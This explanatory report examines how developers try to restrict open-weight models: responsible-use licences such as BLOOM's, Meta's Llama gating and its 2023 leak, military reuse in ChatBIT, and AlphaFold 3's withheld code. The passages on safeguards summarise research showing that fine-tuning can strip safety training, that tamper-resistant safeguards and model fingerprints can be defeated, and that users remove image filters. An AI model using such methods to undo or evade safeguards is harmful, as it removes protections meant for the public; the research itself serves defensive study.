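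The 2025 study covered 1.7 million models, of which almost 650,000 had a licence. It describes adoption as increasing. The number of models with these licences did rise, but their share fell by half, even though the 2025 study used a broader definition that includes any licence with ethical restrictions. Ordinary open-source licences covered 61.5%. The study is not a neutral source, since two of the four people who wrote it had helped to write BLOOM's licence, as they recount with colleagues in *From RAIL to Open RAIL*. But its counts come from public tags that anyone can check.

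Counting tags also gives an obscure variant of Stable Diffusion the same weight as a model with millions of users. In 2024 image generators were the most common type of model under these licences, which the authors attribute to Stable Diffusion. Many of the tags probably come from people who fine-tuned it and kept its licence, as the terms require. By downloads, RAILs ranked only fourth, behind two standard open-source licences and the Creative Commons family.

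Developers who attach conditions also face competition from those who do not. Mistral, Alibaba and Microsoft have all released well-known models without ethical clauses. DeepSeek restricted the uses of its V3 model but then released R1 under the MIT licence. A user who dislikes a condition can therefore often find a free substitute, which keeps *S*, the cost of the best alternative, low.

In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) examined what happens to a model's licence terms after a developer builds it into an application. They collected records of 1.6 million models but traced only the 9,112 with more than 20 "likes". They searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for Python files containing the names of these models. A program then checked that the code ran the model and did not just mention it in a comment, which left about 7,000 models in roughly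 136,000 projects. The researchers scanned each project for licences and used a table of rules to judge whether they were compatible with the model's licence.

They found conflicts in 128,568 of 362,424 links between models and projects (35.5%), which is the basis for their claim that more than a third of moves from model to application drop restrictive clauses. These clauses include bans on commercial use and copyleft duties to share later versions on the same terms, as well as ethical conditions. Still, 84.9% of the conflicts involved a model with a licence written specifically for AI, such as a RAIL, in a project with a permissive licence, such as MIT. Only 0.4% of projects using models under AI licences kept a licence of that kind.

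The result depends heavily on the table of rules. The conflict rate was 3.2% with a table from the European Union and 1.1% with one from an earlier study. Jewitt and colleagues reply that the older tables do not account for AI licences, which is fair, but the 35.5% therefore depends on how they interpret those licences. They assume that an application must include the model's original terms even if its own code has a different licence.

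BLOOM's licence can be read more narrowly. People who distribute the model or a derivative must pass on its use restrictions, but the licence exempts the accompanying code from this duty. An application may contain only a line of code that downloads the model from Hugging Face, where the original licence still applies. A programmer who puts the MIT licence on that code has not obviously distributed the model or freed anyone from its terms. The separate duty to make one's users comply might still apply, so some of these projects may be in breach. The researchers' software could recommend a compatible licence for 86.4% of the conflicts, which suggests that many programmers were careless rather than defiant.

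Omitting a clause is also different from doing what it forbids. A programmer who leaves the terms out of an app that writes birthday poems has harmed nobody. Someone can also use a model for harassment while keeping every clause in the licence. The audit compared licences and did not examine what the applications did. Programs that scan code can detect that a project contains a model, but usually not what people do with it. McDuff and colleagues, who want these licences to succeed, call the tools for tracking adherence "severely lacking".

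### Whether a court would enforce the terms

The fullest legal analysis is *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2025), by Peter Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford. It covers United States law. When it appeared in June 2025, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had gone to court to enforce responsible-use terms, although people had openly used image generators to make sexual images of real people without consent. Developers had closed some accounts, and Meta had sent takedown notices to sites hosting unofficial copies of its Llama model.

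An open-source licence normally relies on copyright. Copying a program without permission is infringement, so the owner can grant permission on conditions and sue anyone who ignores them, including people who never signed anything. If copyright doesn't cover the weights, nobody needs permission to copy them, and the owner can't use it to enforce the conditions.

Henderson and Lemley think copyright probably doesn't protect model weights. American copyright law protects only what a human author has created. In 2023 the US Copyright Office compared prompting an image generator to instructing a commissioned artist, who decides on the details. Training a model is similar, because engineers choose the data and the method but an automatic process sets the billions of weights. Copyright also excludes procedures and methods of operation, and weights are arguably just a procedure for turning an input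 into an output.

A developer could reply that courts already protect compiled software, which no human wrote directly. Henderson and Lemley answer that a compiler translates code that a programmer did write, while weights have no human-written original. A developer might instead claim copyright in the collection of training data and argue that the weights contain it, but most developers scrape their data from the web and own little of it. The claim would also help the authors and artists suing AI companies on the ground that models contain copies of their work.

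The inference code is more likely to have copyright, since programmers wrote it. But users can easily replace it, and BLOOM's licence applies the ethical restrictions not to the code but to the model and its derivatives, the part of the release with the weakest claim to copyright. A judge might still decide that the engineers' choices are creative enough for copyright, since no court had ruled on the question when Henderson and Lemley wrote, and the Copyright Office's guidance concerns a model's outputs.

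Without copyright, a developer has to rely on contract. American courts generally enforce terms that a user accepts by clicking a button, but not terms that are only posted on a website. The official download page for Stable Diffusion now requires a click. But people often upload copies elsewhere with the terms altered or missing, and Henderson and Lemley found a page where visitors could use the model without seeing any terms. A contract binds only those who agree to it, so in the BLOOM example, BigScience might have a claim against the firm but probably not against a customer who had never seen the ban.

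Federal law may make a licence term unenforceable even if both parties agreed to it. State law governs contracts, but the federal Copyright Act overrides state-law rights that are equivalent to copyright, a rule lawyers call *preemption*. Preemption can apply even to material that copyright does not protect, because Congress left some things free for everyone to copy, and private contracts should not be used to remove that freedom.

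Courts disagree about how far this goes. In a 1996 case, *ProCD v. Zeidenberg*, a federal appeals court held that a simple two-party contract is not equivalent to copyright because it binds only its parties. Courts in several parts of the country follow that decision. In 2022 another appeals court rejected a claim by the lyrics website Genius that Google had breached its terms by copying its transcriptions. Genius did not own the lyrics, and the court found that it was really trying to enforce a right to control copying. In 2024 a California judge went further in a case that the social network X brought against a company collecting public posts, ruling that X could not use mass-market terms to build a private copyright system.

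Courts are more likely to enforce terms that forbid harmful uses than terms that forbid competition. A ban on impersonation protects privacy and reputation, which copyright law does not cover, and Henderson and Lemley think a court might well uphold it. The clauses that extend a RAIL's bans to later users are easier to challenge, because they regulate copying and the making of new versions, which copyright law does cover. The clause extending the licence to models trained on BLOOM's outputs looks weakest. A court could therefore enforce the ban on harassment but not the duty to pass it on.

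Developers might also invoke laws against hacking or breaking digital locks, for example against users who remove Stable Diffusion's filter for sexual images. Henderson and Lemley doubt that removing the filter counts as hacking, since the user already lawfully possesses the entire model. The Copyright Office has taken the view that bypassing a model's safeguards does not break the law on digital locks.

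A developer who got past all these obstacles would still have to show **damages**. Contract law usually compensates plaintiffs for their own losses. When someone uses BLOOM for harassment, the victim bears the harm, and BigScience loses no sales because it gives the model away. A company could claim damage to its reputation, but would struggle to put a figure on it. A judge could order the user to stop, although Mitchell notes that an order against someone with no money has no cash value and that lawyers still expect payment.

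It is also unclear who would sue. The licensor of BLOOM is "the participants of BigScience", a group of researchers with no product to defend. Large companies can afford lawyers but have reasons not to sue. Many trained their models on web pages whose terms forbid this. If a company persuaded a court that such terms are binding, it would give the owners of those pages a precedent to use against it. If it lost, it would weaken its own terms and everyone else's. Henderson and Lemley expect companies to enforce their bans on competing products long before their bans on harmful uses.

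For a RAIL, both *p* and *L* in the inequality *G* < *p* × *L* are therefore small. The licensor rarely learns of a breach, and a user it does catch is unlikely to lose much in court.

### Laws or private terms

Henderson and Lemley conclude that legislatures, not companies, should decide which uses of AI to forbid. A law binds everyone, including someone who downloaded the model from an unofficial site, and the public has some say in what it contains. A government can also enforce a law when the developer does not want to enforce its licence. In August 2024 the San Francisco City Attorney sued the operators of websites that used open models to make sexual images of people without their consent. The case relied on California's business law rather than on a licence.

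Henderson and Lemley also think that private terms can do harm. A researcher who tests a model's safeguards may breach the terms, and cautious researchers are more likely than criminals to be deterred. Blanket bans, such as the one on medical advice, may prevent good uses. The terms can also give lawmakers false confidence. In a document for a US House of Representatives hearing in May 2023, Stability AI (2023) described Stable Diffusion as subject to its "ethical use license". California has gone further and written private terms into law. Its AI Transparency Act requires developers to make licensees keep a hidden label on AI-generated content, and to revoke the licence within 96 hours of learning that a licensee has disabled the label. Henderson and Lemley doubt that this will achieve much if the licence is unenforceable. An irrevocable licence like BLOOM's would also be hard to reconcile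 with such a rule.

The best argument for keeping the terms is that some harmful uses are legal and will remain so. The US Constitution's protection of free speech prevents the government from banning much hate speech and disinformation, but a private developer may refuse to help with either. Henderson and Lemley accept this argument and would like courts to enforce some narrow responsible-use terms. They think courts could do so where a user clearly agreed to a specific ban that has little to do with copying, especially in the regions that follow the 1996 decision.

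Licence terms can also influence people whom nobody will ever sue. A company with a legal department may avoid a forbidden use because even winning a lawsuit costs money. SK Telecom, the South Korean phone company, tells readers of its *CreativeML Open RAIL-M Guide* that a fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion carries the same prohibitions as the original. Henderson and Lemley cite research finding that people feel bound by contracts even when the law would not enforce them. But this influence falls mostly on people who have a reputation to protect or who usually read licences, and they are not the people most likely to use a model to harass strangers.

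Mitchell thinks a better-drafted licence could deter more people. It would state explicitly that every user must agree to the restrictions. Developers further down the chain would have to enforce their terms and report suspected violations to the original developer, and victims could sue violators themselves. In the BLOOM example, the stranger could then sue the customer without waiting for the hobbyist, the firm or BigScience to act. But the customer would still need to have agreed to the terms, and better drafting cannot create a copyright in the weights that would bind someone who had not agreed.

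## Llama: weights given to approved researchers, then released under a use policy

BigScience let anyone download BLOOM but restricted how they used it. In February 2023 Meta, the owner of Facebook, instead tried choosing who received LLaMA, its family of four language models with between 7 and 65 billion parameters. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* reported that the models matched or beat much larger ones, such as GPT-3, in tests. Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) presented the release as a way for researchers without large computing budgets to study such models.

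Meta let only approved applicants download the weights. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reports that the company judged applications case by case and considered people from universities, government, civil society and industry laboratories. The licence allowed only non-commercial use, which Meta said would "maintain integrity and prevent misuse".

### The leak

On 3 March, a week after the announcement, someone posted a link to the weights on the anonymous message board 4chan. The files spread through BitTorrent, in which users' computers send each other pieces of a file, so there was no central server to shut down.

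A gate of this kind fails if a single recipient breaks the terms. If each of *n* recipients has an independent chance *q* of leaking the files, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

Meta wanted many researchers to use LLaMA, but each approval made a leak more likely. If each recipient had a one in a thousand chance of leaking the weights (an invented figure), the chance of a leak would be 0.4% with four recipients, the number of partners OpenAI had for GPT-2, and 63% with a thousand.

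Meta did not deny the leak. It told Vice that some people had tried to get around the approval process and that its approach still balanced responsibility and openness. In its *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023), dated 20 March, Meta asked GitHub to remove a project called llama-dl and claimed that most copies of the project also infringed its rights. GitHub applied the notice to all 403 repositories in the project's network. Hugging Face staff member osanseviero announced a similar request from Meta, against a page hosted on that site, in *Legal issue(s)*.

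These notices relied on copyright, but Henderson and Lemley doubt that copyright covers model weights. The notices could still work, because American law protects a website from liability for its users' infringement if it promptly removes material after a complaint. A cautious website therefore has reason to comply before any court has ruled. But notices could not remove the BitTorrent copies, because Meta had no one to notify who could withdraw them.

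Three months later, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. In their letter, published by the US Senate (2023), they accepted that outside researchers could find and fix flaws in open models, and that closed development could entrench a few large firms. But they criticised Meta for releasing LLaMA with "seemingly minimal protections" when a leak was predictable. ChatGPT refused to write a message from a supposed son begging for money, while LLaMA complied. The senators asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them, and whether it had considered access through an API or a restricted environment on its own servers.

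The letter documented only mild misuse of LLaMA, by people who had used the model to write profiles and automate conversations on the dating app Tinder. But its complaint about the form of access was sound, because by then the approval process delayed only the honest researchers who waited for it. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution told CyberScoop that Meta had ended up in "the worst place of all". The model remained relatively closed to the general public, while any malicious person who looked for it could get it.

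### From a gate to a use policy

VentureBeat reported that Meta was planning a commercial version despite the senators' questions. In July 2023 Meta released Llama 2, still distributing the weights rather than moving to hosted access. Members of the public could download them after giving their details and accepting a licence. Most businesses could use the model for free, but a company with more than 700 million monthly users needed separate permission. Meta no longer tried to select its users and, like BigScience, relied on a list of prohibited uses.

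Meta's *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy* groups its prohibitions under four headings: breaking the law or violating others' rights, creating a risk of death or injury, deceiving people, and failing to tell users about a system's known dangers. The second heading covers military uses, warfare, espionage and weapons, which BLOOM's licence left out. It also covers operating critical infrastructure and heavy machinery. Users also must not "allow others to use" the model for these purposes. The policy gives an email address for reporting violations, so Meta relies largely on people to notice and report them.

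The penalty is clearer than in BLOOM's licence. According to ConductAtlas, a site that analyses companies' terms, Meta can end the Llama 3 licence for any breach and require the user to delete the model and everything derived from it. A company that has built Llama into its products could then have to stop a service and rebuild it on another model. The penalty has very little effect on someone working in private, since Meta cannot see whether they have deleted anything.

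AI-Radar's *Meta's Legal Notice and Heretic's Response* reports that in 2026 Meta sent a legal notice to the Heretic Free Software Project, which had published modified versions of Llama. The project removed them from every repository it controlled. Like the GitHub notices, this shows that a legal notice can get public copies removed without a lawsuit when the publisher can be identified and wants to avoid court.

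Meta also attached conditions that had little to do with ethics. The Llama 4 terms grant no rights in its multimodal models (models that handle images as well as text) to people living in the European Union or companies based there. People in the EU may still use products that other firms build with those models. A licence can exclude a region in the same way that it forbids use in weapons, so readers cannot tell from its form which terms protect the public and which protect the company.

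### ChatBIT and the American exception

Llama's use policy banned military use, but Reuters' *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (November 2024) described academic papers showing that Chinese institutions linked to the People's Liberation Army (PLA) had adapted Llama for potential military applications. The main example was ChatBIT, a chatbot for gathering and processing intelligence and supporting operational decisions. Its six developers came from three institutions, two of them under the PLA's Academy of Military Science, according to the Taipei Times version of the story (2024).

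Accounts differ on which model the team used. The Taipei Times reports that it was Llama 2, which the public could download from Meta, while Mobile World Live reports that it was the 13-billion-parameter version of the original Llama. If the team used Llama 2, it ignored a use policy. If it used the original, it either obtained Meta's approval as a research group or took a leaked copy, so Meta's restriction on access failed too.

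Meta told Reuters that any use of its models by the PLA was unauthorised and broke its policy. It also argued that one outdated American model mattered little compared with China's own spending on AI. This argument has some merit, because ChatBIT's developers had trained it on only about 100,000 records of military dialogue, a tiny amount for a language model, and their paper did not establish that any army unit relied on it. But even if the breach did little harm, Meta's argument offers no way to prevent another. RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, concluded that the ban remained hard to enforce because anyone can modify a released model for purposes its developer never intended.

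Journalists found the breach only months after the researchers published their work in June. A team that kept its work secret would probably have escaped notice, so for military users *p*, the chance of detection, depends on their willingness to publish. *L*, the loss they suffer if caught, was close to zero, because Meta could not recall the files and a research institute under the PLA has little to fear from an American contract claim.

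Three days after the Reuters story, Meta announced that it was making Llama available to US government agencies working on defence and national security, and to contractors such as Lockheed Martin and Palantir. It later extended the offer to several American allies. The ban on military use stayed in the policy, but Meta tells developers that government agencies and their partners may ask it to permit prohibited uses.

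Meta thus turned a ban on military use into a rule about which military users had its permission. That is defensible for a company that wants its own country's forces to have good tools, but it is a different ethical commitment from refusing to assist warfare. While it lasted, the ban mainly restrained the military users Meta later proved willing to supply. An American contractor with lawyers and government customers had good reason to wait for the exception, whereas the Chinese researchers went ahead without one.

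### What Meta releases openly in 2026

By 2026 Meta had begun to withhold weights again. In April it launched Muse Spark as a proprietary model. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) calls it a clean break from Llama. In August Meta released Muse Glimmer, a small open model with 30 billion parameters that runs on a home computer. The Indian Express' *Meta launches Muse Glimmer* (2026) describes the release as a partial return to openness. Its licence, Apache 2.0, is a standard open-source licence that doesn't limit what people use the model for.

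In October Meta released a much larger model, with 816 billion parameters. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says that it runs on two high-end desktop computers and comes with "limited commercial terms". The main one, according to Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media*, is that a business with more than $20 million in annual revenue must sign a separate agreement with Meta before selling access to the model as an online service.

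| Date | Model | Who can get the weights | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | LLaMA | Approved researchers | Non-commercial use |
| July 2023 | Llama 2 | The public, after accepting a licence | Prohibited uses; permission needed above 700 million monthly users |
| April 2025 | Llama 4 | The same, with multimodal models closed to EU residents and firms | Prohibited uses, with exceptions that Meta can grant |
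| April 2026 | Muse Spark | Nobody outside Meta | Hosted access |
| August 2026 | Muse Glimmer | The public | Apache 2.0, with no limits on purpose |
| October 2026 | Muse Spark Open | The public, after accepting a licence | Separate agreement for larger firms that sell access |

Muse Spark Open is an open version of Muse Spark 1.2 (PyTorch, *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights*, 2026). Meta had already released version 1.3 in September, and it would not tell Constantin (*Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026) whether it would ever open that version's weights. Meta also intends to keep a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, proprietary. Its AI chief, Alexandr Wang, gives security and performance as reasons and says that the company generally keeps its most advanced models closed (Kitson, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, 2026). Wang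 also expects developers in China to use Muse Spark Open.

Competition helps explain why people now mostly discuss the commercial terms. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) reports that, among models less than a year old, those from China accounted for 17.1% of Hugging Face downloads in the year to August 2025 and those from the United States for 15.8%. The Chinese developer DeepSeek lets companies host and sell its models with no revenue limit, so Meta has little to gain by demanding ethical promises for a model that is no longer its best.

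### Training safeguards to survive fine-tuning

If neither screening applicants nor imposing a use policy reliably restrains people who have the weights, a developer can try to make the model safer by changing its weights. Meta gave Muse Spark Open additional safety training before releasing it and reported strong safeguards in the risk categories it measured. The same announcement recommends software for further training, which is the greatest threat to such safeguards.

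Ordinary safety training rewards a model for refusing harmful requests, but this behavior is stored in the weights, so fine-tuning can undo it. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) adds that users can weaken safeguards by accident when they adapt a model to a harmless task, and that standard tests often miss the damage.

Researchers have responded by rehearsing the attack during training. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues used software that repeatedly simulates an attacker fine-tuning the model. It measures how much harmful ability the attacker recovers, and then adjusts the original weights to make the attack less successful. In simplified form, the training tries to reduce

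*a* × *H* + *b* × *R*

where *H* is the harmful ability that the simulated attacker recovers, *R* is the useful ability that the model loses, and *a* and *b* set the balance between them. Without the second term, the easiest way to defeat every attacker would be to ruin the model.

In the team's tests, the resulting safeguards withstood hundreds of steps of fine-tuning, each a small adjustment of the weights, while conventional safeguards failed much sooner. But Qi, Wei and colleagues re-examined this method and a similar one in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), and found that small changes in the test conditions could make the protection fail. They warned that such evaluations can easily make a safeguard look more durable than it is.

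Better tests would not remove the difficulty, because a developer can test only the attacks it thinks of and must finalize the safeguards before release. Attackers can then try as many attacks as they like in private, and only one has to work.

### Leaving knowledge out

A safeguard added after training has to suppress information the model has already learned. A developer can instead remove hazardous material from the training data so the model never learns it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by training 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without material related to biological threats.

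Their filter first used a list of technical terms to pick out documents that might be hazardous. A small language model then judged many of those documents in more detail, because the list alone would have discarded a lot of ordinary biology. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training. The filtered models did much worse than the ordinary ones on questions about hazardous biology, but not noticeably worse on unrelated subjects.

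The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material by fine-tuning them on relevant text. The filtering remained effective for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words), more than ten times as much fine-tuning as safeguards added after training had withstood. It makes sense that filtering should last longer than training a model to refuse, because an attacker has to supply the missing knowledge rather than just uncover it.

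The result has limits. The attack used roughly one two-thousandth as much text as the original training, which covered about 550 billion tokens, and a well-funded group could train on more. A filtered model could also use hazardous information supplied to it, for example through a search tool. Adding a second kind of safeguard helped, but no combination stopped every attack the team tried. The models were also small, at 6.9 billion parameters, and a much larger one might work out some of the missing knowledge from the harmless science in its training data.

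Evo 2, a model from the Arc Institute in California, learned from about nine trillion letters of DNA and can predict and generate genetic sequences. Its developers published the weights, code and training data, but the data excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes humans, other animals and plants. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues reported in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2025) that the model performed poorly on such viruses as a result. These genomes were unusually easy to separate out because researchers label genomes by species, whereas hazardous passages in ordinary text can appear anywhere.

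Leaving the data out was also partly reversible. In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (2025), Black, Hanke and colleagues found that further training restored some of Evo 2's missing predictive ability, including for viruses that the additional training had not covered. The recovery was weak on one measure, where the retrained model scored 0.6 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The study shows that leaving data out gives less protection when others can obtain the same data and have the skill to use it, though it does not show that Evo 2 became a useful tool for causing harm.

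Both kinds of safeguard restrict abilities that can be used for good or harm. A model that knows nothing about dangerous viruses can't help someone build a weapon or research a vaccine. Meta never tried this with Llama, but a developer who wants to set ethical conditions could publish the filtered model for everyone and host a complete one for vetted researchers, so that the withheld part is the hazardous knowledge.

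That division works only where the forbidden purpose requires special knowledge. ChatBIT's developers wanted a model that could sort through reports and answer questions about them, which a newspaper or a hospital might also want. Filtering that ability out of Llama would leave a language model that wasn't worth releasing.

### Marking a model to identify copies

A fingerprint is a hidden marker that lets a developer recognise its model after someone has copied or renamed it. In one common design, the developer trains the model to give a particular strange answer to a secret question that nobody would ask by chance. If the developer suspects that an online service is running its model, the developer can ask the service the question and check the answer.

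Several secret questions make the evidence much stronger. If an unrelated model has a one in a thousand chance of giving the expected answer to each question, and the answers are independent, its chance of getting five right is one in a thousand trillion. A service that gave all five would struggle to blame coincidence. A developer could also put a different set of questions in each approved recipient's copy. Had Meta done this with LLaMA, it might have been able to identify whose copy reached 4chan. The risk of being identified could deter researchers who fear for their careers, but tracing a leak would not restore Meta's control of the weights.

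In *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024), Xu, Wang and colleagues added fingerprints to 11 language models and could still detect them after further training by users. In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025), Nasery, Hayase and colleagues placed 24,576 fingerprints in a single Llama model with 8 billion parameters without making it noticeably worse. Having many is useful because a developer reveals a secret question each time it uses one.

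Fingerprints are less reliable against someone determined to hide a copy. Earlier tests had mostly considered users who altered a model for other reasons. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025), Nasery and other colleagues defeated ten recently proposed schemes while keeping the models useful. A missing fingerprint therefore can't prove that a model is original, though a clear match is still good evidence of copying.

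The value of a fingerprint match as evidence also depends on the terms of release. If only approved researchers may hold the weights, finding the model on a public website is itself evidence of a breach, but if anyone may download it, a match shows only that someone did. Fingerprints are therefore more useful for enforcing Meta's 2026 commercial terms than the old ban on military use. If a company above the revenue limit sells access to Muse Spark Open under another name, Meta can query the service and compare the answers with its records. Meta cannot query a copy that an intelligence unit runs on a closed network, and even a match would not show what the unit was using the model for.

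## AlphaFold 3: code withheld from a published paper

In May 2024 Google DeepMind published a detailed description of the method behind AlphaFold 3, a program for biologists, in the journal *Nature*, but withheld the program's code and weights. Other groups then set out to rebuild the program from the description.

Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into three-dimensional shapes, and a protein's shape is essential to its function. Finding that shape by experiment can take months or years, according to Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models*. AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind announced in 2020, predicted the shape from the order of the amino acids. Its creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry.

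AlphaFold 3 also predicts how proteins fit together with other molecules. Google's *AlphaFold 3 predicts the structure and interactions of all of life’s molecules* (2024) mentions DNA, and the program also handles RNA and ligands, small molecules that attach to a protein. Many drugs are ligands, so a chemist can use a prediction to see where a candidate drug might attach.

The program first compares each protein with related proteins, because positions that change together in evolution probably touch each other. A diffusion model, the type of program that also generates images, then places the individual atoms, as Scaling Biotech's *Open source protein models* describes. Diffusion starts from random noise, so each random starting point, called a seed, can give a different answer. The program ranks these answers by confidence score.

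### From publication to a gated download

*Nature* published the AlphaFold 3 paper on 8 May 2024. DeepMind had developed the program with Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company that also belongs to Google's parent, Alphabet. Isomorphic had full access and could use the program commercially. Everyone else could use only the AlphaFold Server, a website that allowed ten predictions a day for non-commercial purposes. It accepted only ligands from a fixed list, so a chemist could not enter a new drug molecule. The paper's supplement contained pseudocode, a human-readable outline of the algorithms that cannot be run as a program.

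Biologists had expected more, since DeepMind had released AlphaFold 2's weights and the code for running it. Roland Dunbrack of the Fox Chase Cancer Center reviewed the new paper for *Nature*. Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* reports that he asked repeatedly for the code and never got it. GEN's *AlphaFold 3 angst limited accessibility stirs outcry from researchers* reports that he told the editors that publishing without code would be a mistake, and that they did not show him the revised paper before it appeared.

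Within a week, Dunbrack and nine other scientists, including Wankowicz and Beltrao, had written to the journal. Their letter, *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*, accused *Nature* of failing to enforce its own rules on giving code to reviewers and readers. After more than 500 people had signed it, DeepMind and Isomorphic promised to release the model, with its weights, for academic use within six months. By the end of May, the letter had over 1,000 signatures, and DeepMind had raised the server's limit to 20 predictions a day.

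DeepMind kept the promise on 11 November, 187 days after publication. It released the code under a Creative Commons licence but required scientists to get permission for the weights, according to VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind open sources AlphaFold 3*. Goddard (2024) told a mailing list in *AlphaFold 3 source code released today* that applicants filled in a form and got approval in two or three days.

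The terms exclude companies. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind releases AlphaFold 3 for scientific use* (2024) quotes them as allowing only non-commercial use by, or on behalf of, non-commercial organisations such as universities, research institutes, journalists and government bodies. Maginative's *Google DeepMind Makes AlphaFold 3 Open Source for Academia* reports that users may not train a similar model on the weights or on the program's predictions. Users also may not fine-tune or distil the model. Understanding AI quotes a clause that makes access subject to DeepMind's "sole discretion".

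Some of these conditions also apply to the predictions. *Same Seed, Different Top Prediction* (2026) examines whether AlphaFold 3 gives the same results on different kinds of chips. The researchers released their code under the MIT licence and their input data under a Creative Commons licence, both of which allow commercial use. They released AlphaFold 3's predictions under DeepMind's terms, for non-commercial use only. They left out the weights, which other scientists must request from DeepMind.

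This gate probably works better on academics than Meta's use policy worked on military researchers. Academics publish under their own names, so DeepMind can spot many breaches by reading journals, and anyone who breaks the terms risks being refused the next model. Both *p* and *L* are therefore fairly large in the inequality *G* < *p* × *L*. DeepMind used this leverage mostly to protect a business, but it could have asked for ethical commitments on the same form.

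### The reasons for withholding

Pushmeet Kohli, DeepMind's head of AI science, told *Nature* that the company had to balance access for scientists against Alphabet's wish to pursue drug discovery through Isomorphic. A company may reasonably keep a valuable program to itself, and if *Nature* had insisted on the code, Alphabet might have published nothing. This commercial interest explains why DeepMind withheld the code from competitors, but not why a reviewer could not see it. DeepMind could have given Dunbrack confidential access, or a version of the server without the limits.

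Biosecurity was a weaker reason for withholding the code in this case. Magdalena Skipper, *Nature*'s editor-in-chief, told Retraction Watch that biosecurity is one of many factors the journal considers when deciding whether to require code. But John Jumper, one of the paper's senior authors, reportedly told journalists that the developers had consulted more than 50 experts and concluded that the benefits to science far outweighed the added biosecurity risk. DeepMind's terms also look commercial. They admit a university biologist and exclude a company developing a cancer drug, whereas terms designed to stop weapons research would depend on what applicants intended to do, regardless of where they worked.

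*Nature* defended its exception in an editorial. The editors wrote that most of the world's research is privately funded and much of it never reaches a peer-reviewed journal, so journals should work with companies to get it reviewed. Skipper said that when code can't be open, the journal asks for alternatives such as pseudocode. Critics replied that *Nature* had one standard for universities and another for companies. Anshul Kundaje, a geneticist at Stanford, accepted that companies have no duty to share their products but called the paper an advertisement. ASBMB's *Why AlphaFold3 needs to be open source* argued that DeepMind should have settled for a preprint or a blog post until it was ready to release everything needed to reproduce the results.

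The critics are right about peer review. Skipper described a policy of making code available "upon reasonable request", and a reviewer's request is as reasonable as any. The editors have a better case on the pseudocode, because it gave outsiders a method they might not otherwise have seen.

### What outsiders could not check

A cell biologist studying one pair of proteins could get useful answers from the server, but Dunbrack pointed out that specialists who develop new methods need to run predictions in bulk. For example, AlphaFold 3 is more accurate on antibodies when it tries many seeds, and researchers have tested it with 1,000 per structure. The server ran one seed per job and allowed ten jobs a day, so checking a single structure this way would have taken 100 days. The server also did not accept new drug molecules, so outside researchers could not test the claims about them.

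Other kinds of research need the weights or the training code. After AlphaFold 2, the OpenFold project wrote its own training code and used it to study how the program learned. The researchers found that a version trained only on one common protein shape, the helix, could still predict the rough geometry of another, the sheet, and that the program reached 90% of its final accuracy in the first 3% of its training. DeepMind's November release did not allow such experiments on AlphaFold 3, since the terms forbid even fine-tuning.

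The release did allow large tests, which soon revealed weaknesses. In February 2025 outside researchers published Runs N' Poses, a benchmark that measures how well programs place ligands unlike those in their training data. Isomorphic Labs (2026) acknowledges that benchmarks show AlphaFold 3 can struggle with unfamiliar structures. *Evaluating Deep Learning Based Structure Prediction Methods on Antibody-Antigen Complexes* found a similar decline in performance for antibodies. Hitawala and Gray (2025), in *What does AlphaFold3 learn about antibody and nanobody docking*, reported that AlphaFold 3 run with one seed positioned antibodies with high accuracy only 10.2% of the time.

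None of this shows that the *Nature* paper was wrong, and AlphaFold 3 still did better than the rivals in both antibody studies. But scientists can use the tests to judge when to distrust a prediction. Withholding the weights delayed that information by about six months, so people who used the server between May and November did not have it.

### The re-creations

Several groups began rebuilding AlphaFold 3 almost immediately. Most of the licences in the table come from *AlphaFold3-family model weights, converted to run in one package*, an online collection of rival models. The 2024 antibody results come from Hitawala and Gray, and those for the last three models come from Tamarind Bio's *The Open Models that Outperform AlphaFold3*. Tamarind used FoldBench, a benchmark that includes 172 places where an antibody meets its target. It judged success by DockQ, a score from 0 to 1 that measures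 how closely the predicted contact matches the real one. The usual threshold for success is 0.23, and a score above 0.8 means high quality.

| Date | Model and developer | Licence | Release and known cost | Accuracy compared with AlphaFold 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Chai-1 (Chai Discovery) | Apache 2.0 | Weights and code | High-accuracy antibody predictions: 0%, against 10.2% |
| By November 2024 | HelixFold3 (Baidu) | Non-commercial | Weights and code | Less accurate than Protenix-v1 |
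| 20 November 2024 | Boltz-1 (MIT) | Open source | Weights and code | High-accuracy antibody predictions: 4.08%, against 10.2% |
| June 2025 | Boltz-2 (MIT) | MIT | Weights and code | About a ninth as many high-quality antibody predictions, in Isomorphic's test |
| October 2025, updated March 2026 | OpenFold3 (OpenFold) | Apache 2.0 | Weights, code and training data; about $17 million of computing | Close on most tasks, behind on ligands and antibodies |
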